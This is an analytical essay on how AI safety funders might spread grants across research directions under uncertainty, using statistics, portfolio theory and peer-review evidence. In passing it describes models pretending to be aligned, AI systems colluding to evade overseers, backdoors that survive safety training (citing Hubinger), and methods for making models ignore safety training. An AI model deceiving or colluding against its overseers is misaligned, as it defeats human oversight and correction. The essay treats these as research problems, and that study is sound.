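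If the typical error were the same for both options, shrinking the estimates would leave A ahead. The optimizer's curse changes decisions mainly when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. Nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors and range from 36 to 60. The tenth has a nearly exact label of 50. Someone who picks the box labelled 60 gets 45 coins, when the tenth box would have given them about 50. In AI safety, the research directions with the highest estimates often have the least evidence behind them.

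The correction needs a prior, which may be as hard to defend as the original credences. If we assume the average direction does 4 units of good instead of 3, the revised estimates are 4.2 for A and 4.0 for B, and A ranks first again. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that such Bayesian remedies are often unrealistic when people poorly understand the uncertainty, and that not all uncertainty should be expressed as precise probabilities.

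However, a funder can get some of the numbers from its own records. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole group of estimates to help work out how far to adjust each one. For example, two programme officers could score the same 30 proposals independently. If their errors are unrelated and about equally large, the correlation between their scores estimates w. With a correlation of 0.36, a proposal that one officer scored 10 points above the average should count as only 3.6 points above it. If the officers share mistakes, the correlation will be too high and the funder will shrink the scores too little.

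### Equal shares

Investors have a simpler response to noisy estimates, which is to put the same amount into everything. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested this rule, known as 1/N, against 14 models that estimate the best portfolio from past returns. The models included several designed to reduce the damage from estimation errors. The authors used seven sets of market data and judged each portfolio on returns that had played no part in choosing it. They compared the portfolios on three measures:

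- the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much returns fluctuate
- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the guaranteed return that an investor would accept instead
- turnover, or how much trading the portfolio needs

None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of them. The models needed estimates of each asset's average return and of how assets move together, and errors in those estimates outweighed the gain from choosing the weights carefully. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the study and stated their finding in the title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* also offers a way to beat 1/N, so economists haven't settled how good the rule is.

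The result is a reason for funders to avoid elaborate formulas for dividing a budget, but it's a weak argument for equal shares in AI safety. Two of the three measures reward steadier returns, which a funder that cares only about expected results doesn't need. Market prices also tend to remove obvious bargains, so an investor who buys a bit of everything rarely does very badly. Research proposals have no similar pricing mechanism, and a funder that gave equal amounts to every applicant would pay for a lot of poor work. Even the 1/N rule requires someone to decide how many options to fund.

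With constant returns, funding the direction with the highest estimate does better on average than splitting the money equally, even when the estimates are very noisy. Suppose three directions have true values that typically differ from the average by 1, and the funder's estimate of each is typically off by 2. The direction with the highest estimate will look about 1.9 units better than average but will actually be only about 0.4 units better. Equal shares would gain nothing over the average. They would do as well only if the estimates contained no information, in which case picking a direction at random would also do as well.

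### What a funder that wants the best expected results can accept

A funder committed to maximising expected value can respond to deep uncertainty by averaging the credences it considers reasonable. If its credence in A could reasonably be anywhere from 35% to 60%, it can use an average of, say, 48%. With constant returns, only the average matters, so uncertainty about the credence is no reason to spread the money. Supporters of hedging reply that averaging requires a weight for each possible credence, and the funder can't defend those weights either.

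Both sides can agree about some cases. If A has the highest credence in every set of credences the funder finds reasonable, the funder should back A. If A comes first in some sets and B in others, neither has a clearly higher expected value, and the funder may choose a split without doing anything it believes to be worse. The expected value lost by hedging depends on how close the options are. In the two-direction example, the 57/43 split loses about 9% of the expected value at the midpoints. In the running example, splitting the money into equal thirds loses a third, taking the credences at face value.

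The strongest argument for such a funder to spread its money is that grants can show it which direction works. In a variant of the x-pox story, infections come in two waves. If the agency splits the treatments in the first wave, it learns which one works and can save everyone in the second. Manski calls this adaptive diversification and gives an example from schools. Pupils under the usual curriculum complete an average of 2.7 years of high school, while under a new programme the average could be anything from 0 to 4. Minimax regret assigns 32.5% of pupils to the programme. As results from the first group arrive and narrow the range, the share for later groups rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%.

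In the running example, the funder could spend $30 million in the first year and the remaining $70 million after seeing the results. In the first year, it could give each direction $10 million, or give A all $30 million and switch to B if A turns out to be useless. If the first year always shows whether a funded direction is useful, the useful direction receives an average of $80 million under the first plan and $71 million under the second. If the first year reveals nothing, the averages are $45 million and $50 million. Spreading is better once the chance of a clear answer exceeds about 36%.

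This argument does not require the funder to be averse to risk or regret, and it applies even with constant returns. It is strongest for directions such as control, where a year of experiments might show that a method fails. It is weaker for agent foundations, where the funder may learn very little from a year of work about whether it will matter.

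## Are the different research directions really separate bets?

In the running example, exactly one of the three directions is useful, so a funder that pays for all three is certain to include it. Funding several real directions doesn't guarantee a useful one, because several can fail for the same reason. If a dozen teams build monitoring tools that work only on systems like today's, a change in how companies build AI could make all of them useless. Directions that tend to succeed or fail together because they share an assumption are correlated bets. A funder with 200 grants in such directions may have little more protection than one with 20.

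### Five directions and one assumption

Suppose a funder supports five directions, each with a 20% chance of success. If the directions are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%.

Now suppose that all five depend on one assumption, which is 40% likely to be true, and that each direction succeeds half the time when it is true. Each direction still has a 20% chance of success (0.4 × 0.5), so a funder that assessed them one at a time would notice no difference. But if the assumption is false, they all fail. Therefore

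chance that at least one succeeds = 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 39%.

However many directions of this kind the funder adds, the chance can never rise above 40%.

The loss is much smaller when the assumption is probably true. If it were 90% likely and each direction still had a 20% chance overall, the chance of at least one success would be 64%, close to the 67% for independent directions. So funders should worry most about shared assumptions they seriously doubt.

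It can also work out what a different kind of direction would add. Four directions that depend on the 40% assumption have a 37.5% chance of at least one success. The table shows how various choices for a fifth direction would change that chance.

| Fifth direction | Its own chance of success | Chance that at least one of the five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the same assumption | 20% | 39% |
| Doesn't depend on the assumption | 20% | 50% |
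| Works only if the assumption is false | 20% | 58% |
| Doesn't depend on the assumption | 2% | 39% |

An independent direction with a 2% chance of success is worth as much here as a fifth correlated one with a 20% chance.

Correlation does harm when one success would be enough, or nearly enough, but it isn't always bad. In both versions of the example, an average of one direction in five succeeds, so a funder that values every success equally has no reason to mind the shared assumption. If safety required at least three of the methods to work together, the shared assumption would raise the chance of that from 6% to 20%, because the successes would coincide.

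### What the directions assume

Researchers in quite different directions often rely on the same few assumptions:

- Later AI systems will resemble today's. In an entry on a direction that tries to avoid this assumption, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* warns that probes, which read a model's internal state, would not carry over to AI that ran on something very different, such as brain-like hardware.
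- There is enough time to finish the work. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe Google DeepMind's plan. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on methods that fit easily into the way companies already train models.
- Progress will be gradual. The same plan relies on there being no large, sudden jumps in general capability, so that researchers can test their methods on each generation of models and find the flaws before the next.
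- Developers will adopt the methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the common term "safety tax" for the money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe. A rule that nobody may build anything more capable than the AI of 2010 would be safe, but its tax is so high that many developers would ignore it.

The 2025 survey's website has a page on each research direction that briefly explains how the work is supposed to help. *Inference-time* (2025), on steering a model by changing its internal representations, and *Inoculation prompting* (2025), on asking for mild misbehaviour during training so that it doesn't spread, list the same ten or so assumptions, word for word. These include that progress is generally smooth, that models find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that models learn roughly human concepts. A funder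 who makes one grant in each of these two directions is therefore backing two projects that depend on nearly all the same assumptions.

The next table adds four directions, using the survey's main list and the pages *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) and *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025). Some entries in the middle column are inferences from the reviewers' descriptions.

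| Direction | What has to be true | What it should cope with |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Progress is smooth and models find deception hard | Unwanted behaviour in models like today's |
| Inoculation prompting | The same | Mild misbehaviour that would otherwise spread |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Probes and steering still work on later systems | Hidden goals |
| Safeguards, such as filters and monitors | Attackers can't get through the outer layers | Flaws in the model itself |
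| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker model's feedback still helps a much stronger one | Models more capable than their supervisors |
| Control | Operators can catch sabotage | Models that work against their operators |

Steering and control are close to being opposite bets on how easily models can deceive people. Steering may be enough if deception is hard for models, but if it's easy, steering may fail and control becomes much more important. A funder that backs both has some protection against being wrong about deception, which it wouldn't get from backing steering and inoculation prompting.

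These descriptions are rough. The reviewers say that they aren't specialists in most of the field and spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter found made-up titles in one entry. The lists may therefore be identical partly because of copying. Researchers who work on steering might also reject some of the assumptions, so a funder should ask them.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

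Dung and Mai tried most directly to find out whether alignment techniques fail separately or together. They start from defence in depth, the engineering principle of stacking several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is worse than relying on a single technique that fails 1% of the time. Even a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten would keep the risk at 1% or more.

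The seven techniques they compare are:

- human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score well
- AI feedback, where another AI does the rating by written principles
- weak-to-strong generalization
- debate
- representation engineering, which finds and changes the internal patterns that stand for concepts such as honesty, much as in steering
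- Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own
- iterated amplification, where a person splits a hard task among AI assistants, developers train a stronger AI on the result, and the cycle repeats

Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- Cost: developers can't or won't pay the safety tax.
- Jumps: capabilities become extreme or rise suddenly.
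- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems help one another to get around their overseers.
- Narrow training: teaching a model one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.
- Checking: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: what a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

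Dung and Mai reasoned about each of the 49 combinations, drawing on published work. For example, gorillas couldn't judge a debate between humans, so at some level of capability humans may be unable to judge a debate between AI systems. They therefore count jumps as a danger to debate. In the table, "yes" means they think the condition could defeat the technique, and a question mark means they are unsure.

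| Technique | Cost | Jumps | Deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
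| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three techniques that developers could most easily adopt are human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization. They share five weaknesses, any one of which could defeat all three, even if a funder supported them all. Adding debate would remove only deception from the list of shared weaknesses. Adding representation engineering instead would leave two, deception and generalization.

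Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because generalisation is the only condition that threatens both. But they assess the conditions one at a time in the table. They mark a sudden jump as a threat to debate and early deception as a threat to representation engineering, so a jump that brought deception could defeat both.

They also favour Scientist AI, which has the fewest definite weaknesses. Its one definite weakness, that developers won't pay for it, is serious because a technique can't protect anyone if it isn't used. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue it because they face less competitive pressure.

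Dung and Mai's comparison rests on careful reasoning rather than experiments, and they call it highly exploratory. They count a condition as a weakness if it creates any non-negligible chance of failure, so a "yes" could mean a 3% chance or a 90% chance. Their text and table also disagree in places. For example, the table lists neither deception nor collusion as a weakness of iterated amplification, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would raise its number of weaknesses from two to four.

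Dung and Mai cite experimental evidence that safety techniques can fail together. Hubinger and colleagues gave models a hidden "backdoor" that made them misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Human feedback, training on good examples and training against attacks could all fail to remove it, even in combination.

Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, control and safety evaluations, which they expect to be useful partly because these methods work differently. Google DeepMind's plan includes such methods as a second line of defence. Its researchers first try to train an aligned model, then treat it as an untrusted insider, watching what it does and limiting what it can reach. A funder whose grants all go to training methods could get more protection from funding this second line than from funding another training method, although both lines rely on gradual progress.

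### Where the people and the money are

The 2025 reviewers estimated that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its output. This category covers the cheap, widely used methods that share the most weaknesses in Dung and Mai's table. The reviewers estimated that 2 to 20 people work on weak-to-strong generalization.

The reviewers' lists of recent outputs are just as uneven. They include 57 outputs on attempts to make current models misbehave, 44 on sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts), 34 on capability evaluations and 22 on control. Agent foundations has ten, debate six and Scientist AI two. The reviewers admit that their lists mostly capture work that is easy to write up as a paper, so the counts understate slower and less conventional research.

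They also guessed which core problems each direction could help with. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), another page on the survey's website, lists 24 directions for the difficulty of specifying human values and six for the difficulty of building a system that accepts correction. But the 24 are not all separate attempts if many of them need the same assumption.

Grants were concentrated too, at least in 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants database, counted $28 million in technical safety grants that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Funding for everything else had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million. The analyst sorted most grants by name alone, and the total looks too low. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset on the field's history, the foundation put the year's figure at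 about $50 million. Even if none of the missing $22 million went to evaluations and benchmarks, they would still have received about 38% of the money.

Most of those evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. The teams measured different things, but their work helps only if somebody acts on the results. The analyst worried that the field would learn exactly when dangerous systems appear without preventing anyone from building them. If that is right, adding more benchmarks doesn't spread the risk.

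The foundation's next call for proposals covered much more than benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) lists 21 areas. Stars mark its favourites, which it encourages applicants to choose, and daggers mark those where it set a high bar. But the number of areas doesn't show how many of them could fail together.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* covers more funders, with 79 grants and programmes worth $764 million up to mid-2026. Field-building received $326 million, or 43%, and evaluations received about $97 million. About $66 million of the evaluation money came from Canadian, Australian and European Union programmes, so evaluations could lose much of their funding if governments lost interest. Several directions can also lose the same private funder at once, as happened when the FTX Future Fund stopped paying in November 2022.

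For interpretability, the same dataset shows only about $1 million in grants, although the number of papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. That figure leaves out AI companies' spending on their own teams and a $50 million investment in the interpretability start-up Goodfire. The dataset also counts some government budgets that may not have been spent. It is a better guide to what governments and foundations label as interpretability or evaluations than to how much work can be funded in each direction.

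### Is it worth paying for something different?

Some people conclude that funders should look for approaches that have little in common with the rest. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* makes this argument about Redwood, ARC, Anthropic and Ought, which were then new research groups. Their approaches differed from that of the older Machine Intelligence Research Institute but were correlated with one another, because they drew on current machine learning and on ideas close to those of the researcher Paul Christiano. The piece argues that having many more uncorrelated approaches would make the world much more likely to survive, and that these need not add risk as long as they are theoretical.

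This argument has taken a new form now that funding has grown and powerful AI is expected sooner. A funder with decades to spare could back one approach and start on another if it failed, but if only a few years remain, the alternatives have to be under way already. And when money is plentiful, rejecting a good but unfamiliar project can be a worse mistake than funding a poor one. Funders tend to prefer proposals whose results applicants can describe in advance, so they may miss a whole type of work without deciding that it is bad.

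But short timelines also count against new approaches. Shah and colleagues note that some methods could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. A theoretical direction might have a 20% chance of success if it had 15 years, which would make it an excellent fifth direction in the example above. If it had only four years, its chance might be 1%, which is below the 2% needed to match another correlated direction. On this view, people should spend the remaining time improving existing approaches and persuading AI companies to use them.

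Agreement among researchers can also be a good sign. If several of them started with different views and each concluded that the same problem mattered most, asking some to change direction for the sake of variety could waste what they had learned. This argument is weaker if they reached the same view by reading and talking to one another, since experts who rely on the same sources tend to make the same errors. The complaint about the newer research groups was that they had too much in common from the start.

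A funder needs some reason to think an unusual research direction could work, beyond its being different from the others. Hopeless projects are also uncorrelated with everything else, and there is no limit to how many a funder could find. The lower a direction's chance of success, the harder that chance is to estimate, and a funder may struggle to tell a 2% chance from a 0.02% one.

Krakovna mentions that funders could protect unfamiliar work by filtering proposals for quality and then holding a lottery among those that pass. That would stop evaluators from always choosing what they know best. It wouldn't reduce correlation much, though, because if nine in ten acceptable proposals share an assumption, about nine in ten winners will too.

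A more direct method is to list the few assumptions each grant would be useless without, then add up the money that depends on each assumption. If $80 million of a $100 million budget depends on later AI systems resembling today's, the funder can look for good proposals that don't.

The programme officer could use the same reasoning for the debate laboratory, which she gives a 24% chance of producing a usable method. Suppose her foundation already supports the five correlated directions in the example, and that there is a 39% chance at least one of them succeeds. If debate is independent of them, funding it raises that chance by about 15 percentage points. If it depends on the same assumption as they do, the increase is less than one percentage point.

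## How well can anyone pick research that will succeed?

The programme officer's 24% for the debate laboratory and the credences of 50%, 30% and 20% in the running example are all estimates. How much a funder should rely on them depends partly on how well people can predict which research will succeed. Nobody has followed enough AI safety grants for long enough to measure this. Medicine and energy have better records, because funders there have scored thousands of proposals and researchers have checked what became of the work.

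### What reviewers' scores predict

Committees of scientists score grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Each application gets a percentile that ranks it against others the same committee saw that year, where 0 is the best. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these percentiles with the results of 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that scored ten points worse produced about 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents.

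Li and Agha compared grants from the same committee and year. The gap in citations between grants with better and worse scores was just under 20%, and about three quarters of it remained after they allowed for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. The reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a list of past papers. Their scores were most useful for spotting exceptional work, and added nothing to an applicant's record for screening out work that hardly anyone would cite.

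Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, since NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half only about 54% of the time. Grants in the top two percentiles did noticeably better, but 17% of those with the best percentile, 0, produced no citations at all.

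*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that reviewers can recognise the best 2% of applications and the weak ones, but can't rank those in between. Most funders have to set their cutoff within that middle group.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Half of the grants in Li and Agha's data had 116 or fewer citations, but a few had so many that the average was 291. With that much variation, a score can predict one grant's citations poorly and still be useful across many grants. Even in Fang and colleagues' narrower sample, each one-point improvement in score came with about ten more citations on average, although part of that may reflect a general rise in citations over the years. Such a weak signal can help a foundation that makes 200 grants, but one that puts half its budget into its top-rated proposal has little reason to be confident that the proposal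 will do better than the runner-up.

Neither analysis covers the applications that NIH rejected. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) adds that NIH funds only a few poorly scored applications, which are not typical of the rest, and that it asks applicants to address reviewers' criticisms before it funds them. Both practices could make reviewers look worse at prediction than they are.

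Citations are also a poor measure of what a safety funder wants. A paper on a new training method might get hundreds of citations because the method makes models more capable, while a company might quietly adopt a monitoring technique that hardly anyone cites.

### How often reviewers agree

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran mock NIH panels in which 43 reviewers assessed 25 real applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. In the university's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier explains that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

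Discussion among grant reviewers helped less than it appeared to. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Panel members had persuaded one another, but a different panel would have settled on different scores. A funder whose committee agrees after discussion has therefore learned little about whether the committee is right.

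The experiment was a hard test of whether reviewers agree, because NIH had funded all 25 applications, and reviewers find it easier to tell good from bad than good from very good. Reviewers agreed much more in two sets of American data that included every application, good and bad. But when 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had turned down, they agreed poorly.

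The largest body of evidence comes from *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, averaged between 0.50 and 0.65, depending on the funder. Researchers usually want at least 0.75.

Only 3% of the disagreement between reviewers came from lasting habits, such as one being harsher than the rest. Much more depended on the particular application, and over half had no identifiable source. Hesselberg and colleagues therefore doubt that changing reviewers' behaviour would help much. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, though the researchers had expected them to agree more.

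A funder can buy reliability by adding reviewers. If a single reviewer's score has reliability r, then

reliability of the average of n reviewers = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In the earlier studies that Hesselberg and colleagues cite, r ranges from 0.17 to 0.37, so a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75. With r at 0.3, three reviewers give 0.56 and ten give 0.81. High reliability means that ten reviewers' average will be close to what another ten similar people would have said, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because all twenty may share a mistake. With $2 million at stake, the programme officer might reasonably pay for ten separate reviews of the debate laboratory, but for a $50,000 grant, the reviews could cost more than they are worth.

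### When a funder overrules its reviewers

ARPA-E, an American government agency, funds risky research on energy technology. It collects outside reviews of every proposal but lets its programme directors, technical experts on three-year contracts, recommend whichever proposals they like, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used this arrangement to study what happens when one informed person overrules the reviewers.

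Goldstein and Kearney had the reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals made to ARPA-E from 2009 to 2015. The agency's directors leaned towards proposals with better scores but often overruled the reviewers. If ARPA-E had chosen only the proposals with the highest average scores, 55% of the 165 projects it completed by the end of 2015 would not have been funded. Goldstein and Kearney compared that 55% with the projects that would have won on scores alone, allowing for grant size, programme and type of organisation.

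| Result by the end of the study | Share of all projects | Difference for overruled projects, in percentage points | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement, such as private investment | 32% | +3 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of these | 75% | +4 | −10 to +18 |
| All of these | 8% | −2 | −17 to +13 |

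The overruled projects did about as well as the others, although the ranges are wide enough that there could be a substantial difference in either direction. Projects that at least one reviewer had rated especially low were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney couldn't see what became of the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected, and it takes decades to learn whether an energy technology has succeeded. Kearney is an investor at a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

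The result could mean that the directors saw merits the reviewers missed. It could also mean that the scores contain so little information that ignoring them does no harm, in which case the directors needed no special skill. The NIH data give some support to the first explanation. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's sample had percentiles worse than 50, and these did better than expected from their scores. But NIH staff rarely fund grants with such poor scores and may save these exceptions for outstanding cases, while ARPA-E's directors overruled the reviewers about half the time.

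The directors were also more likely to fund a proposal if one reviewer loved it, and another reviewer's low score didn't deter them. Some funders have made this a rule. But disagreement among reviewers isn't necessarily a good sign in itself. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 funded biomedical applications and found that better average scores were associated with more citations, but greater disagreement was not.

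A programme officer in AI safety resembles an ARPA-E director more than an NIH committee. Each ARPA-E director designs a programme around a technical problem and chooses projects to suit it. But energy research has much clearer targets. One programme aimed for electric car batteries that cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when they typically cost $800 to $1,200. A safety funder has no comparable number for judging whether a method for overseeing powerful AI is nearly good enough, so it may take longer to discover that a confident programme officer has poor judgement.

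### Predicting which AI idea will work

The most direct test of judgement about AI research comes from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked 25 natural language processing researchers which idea did better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each one. The pairs covered five topics, including alignment.

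The majority of the five experts picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about what coin tosses would give. Complicated mathematics often misled them into choosing an idea that didn't work. Wen and colleagues also took the best expert on each topic, and together these five people got 60%. That is no evidence of skill, because if five people tossed coins for nine pairs each, the best of them would get about 69% on average.

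Wen and colleagues then trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It picked the better idea in 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4%. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, which also covered other fields, it was right 77% of the time. Without the training, it did little better than chance. Wen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model's choice changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas, so some of its wrong answers were inconsistent choices.

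The experts' and the trained model's scores differed by only seven pairs. Coin tosses would get at least 29 out of 45 right about 4% of the time. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, so the experts might have done better on ordinary ones. The result for the full test is much more reliable. The trained model also got 63.6% on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another study, so its accuracy didn't come only from memorized papers.

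*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with smaller models, which matched or beat the leading general-purpose models after training. It covers only language processing research and does not show how much such a model would help someone make a shortlist.

These results should worry a funder that relies on quick opinions from experts. A programme officer choosing between two ways of detecting deception might learn more from a cheap trial of both than from asking five specialists for their instincts. She can also investigate for weeks, talk to the applicants and look at early results, which the experts in Wen and colleagues' study couldn't do.

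But a benchmark result is only one part of what makes a grant worthwhile. The model predicts which of two methods will score higher on an existing test, but not whether the test measures anything that matters for safety or whether a company will use the method. For a theoretical grant in agent foundations, there may be no test.

### Backing people

Many safety grants support a person more than a particular project. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, has made many such grants. In one round, its evaluators gave $875,150 to 21 grantees after a mix of independent voting and discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). At least two years after the grantees from that round and the one before it were funded, Sempere (2021) looked up what had become of them in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*.

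| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

By these figures, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, though Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. He found that rate disappointing, but thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes.

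The judgements are rough. Sempere relied mainly on quick internet searches, left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest, and found that some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had done unpublished or hard-to-find work. If all six unknown cases went well, the share that went well would be 74%. Not all the grants were for research. One success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but nobody knows how many viewers became researchers or donors as a result.

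Even perfect information about these 23 grants wouldn't show whether the fund had chosen well, because Sempere didn't compare them with the applicants it rejected. A funder could make that comparison by following up the applicants it narrowly rejected. Suppose half of its grantees succeed, compared with 40% of these near misses. The funder would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 30% of the near misses succeeded, about 90 in each group would be enough. Most safety funders would need years to collect even the smaller number.

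Sempere noticed that applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. He pictures someone who pursues an idea unpaid, shows that they can do it, and then gets a grant. This is a useful test for funders, but it favours people who can afford to work for nothing.

Other sciences also provide some evidence that funders can recognise promising people. Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008), in *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?*, followed 965 applicants to two European programmes for young biologists, 796 of whom the committees had rejected. The successful applicants later published more and better-cited work than the rejected ones, though the awards themselves probably account for part of that difference. The committees also misjudged between a quarter and a half of the applicants.

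How funders treat researchers after choosing them may matter as much as the choice. *Funding Breakthrough Research at the NIH* (Azoulay, 2015) describes how NIH's project grants discouraged scientists from pursuing work outside the aims in their proposals. Azoulay writes that doing so "bordered on career suicide" for a researcher without a permanent job. He, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso had earlier compared NIH-funded scientists with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that supports people for several years at a time, lets them change course and tolerates early failure.

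The Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than NIH-funded scientists with similar records, and moved into new topics more often. They also had more flops, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. But the comparison is not an experiment. The institute picks people it thinks are about to do great things, an advantage that matching on past records can't fully remove, and it also gives them a lot of money.

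The case for long grants to people may be stronger in AI safety than in biology, because the systems researchers study change quickly. A three-year plan for experiments on today's models could be out of date after a year, and a good researcher should be free to drop it. But these biologists already had distinguished records. A new safety researcher may have two papers and a reference from a friend of the funder, so a one-year grant with a good chance of renewal makes more sense than five years of funding with the freedom to change direction.

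### Judging a whole direction

Nobody has tested predictions about research directions the way Li and Agha tested grant scores. There are too few directions, and they take too long to succeed or fail. Interpretability has at least developed far enough that some early hopes can be checked against evidence.

One of those hopes was the sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a much simpler method, a linear probe, had worked better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders and later that year argued for judging interpretability by whether it helps with practical problems. Meanwhile, in April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set his company the goal of using interpretability to reliably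 detect most problems in models by 2027.

So two of the best-informed groups in the world placed different bets within a few weeks of each other, based on much the same evidence. A funder that wanted to defer to the experts on interpretability would have had to choose which group to follow.

The disappointment was limited to one technique, though, since the linear probe that outperformed it also reads a model's internal state and so is also an interpretability tool. A good team paid to work on interpretability could have changed methods and carried on, whereas a funder that had paid for three years of work on sparse autoencoders, with a list of promised results, would have had much less to show for its money. Funders that back a direction because they trust its general aim therefore have reason to let the researchers choose the technique.

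A funder may not be able to identify which experts understand the larger questions by checking how well they predict smaller ones. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records about AI progress over the next few years and the risk of human extinction by 2100. By 2025, it could score many of the short-term answers. Both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and people who were more worried about the long-term risk had been neither clearly more nor clearly less accurate than the others.

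A good forecasting record is a reason to trust someone about how fast AI will improve over the next year or two. But it doesn't help a funder decide whether to believe a pessimist or an optimist about the danger, and that choice often determines whether agent foundations or control looks more promising.

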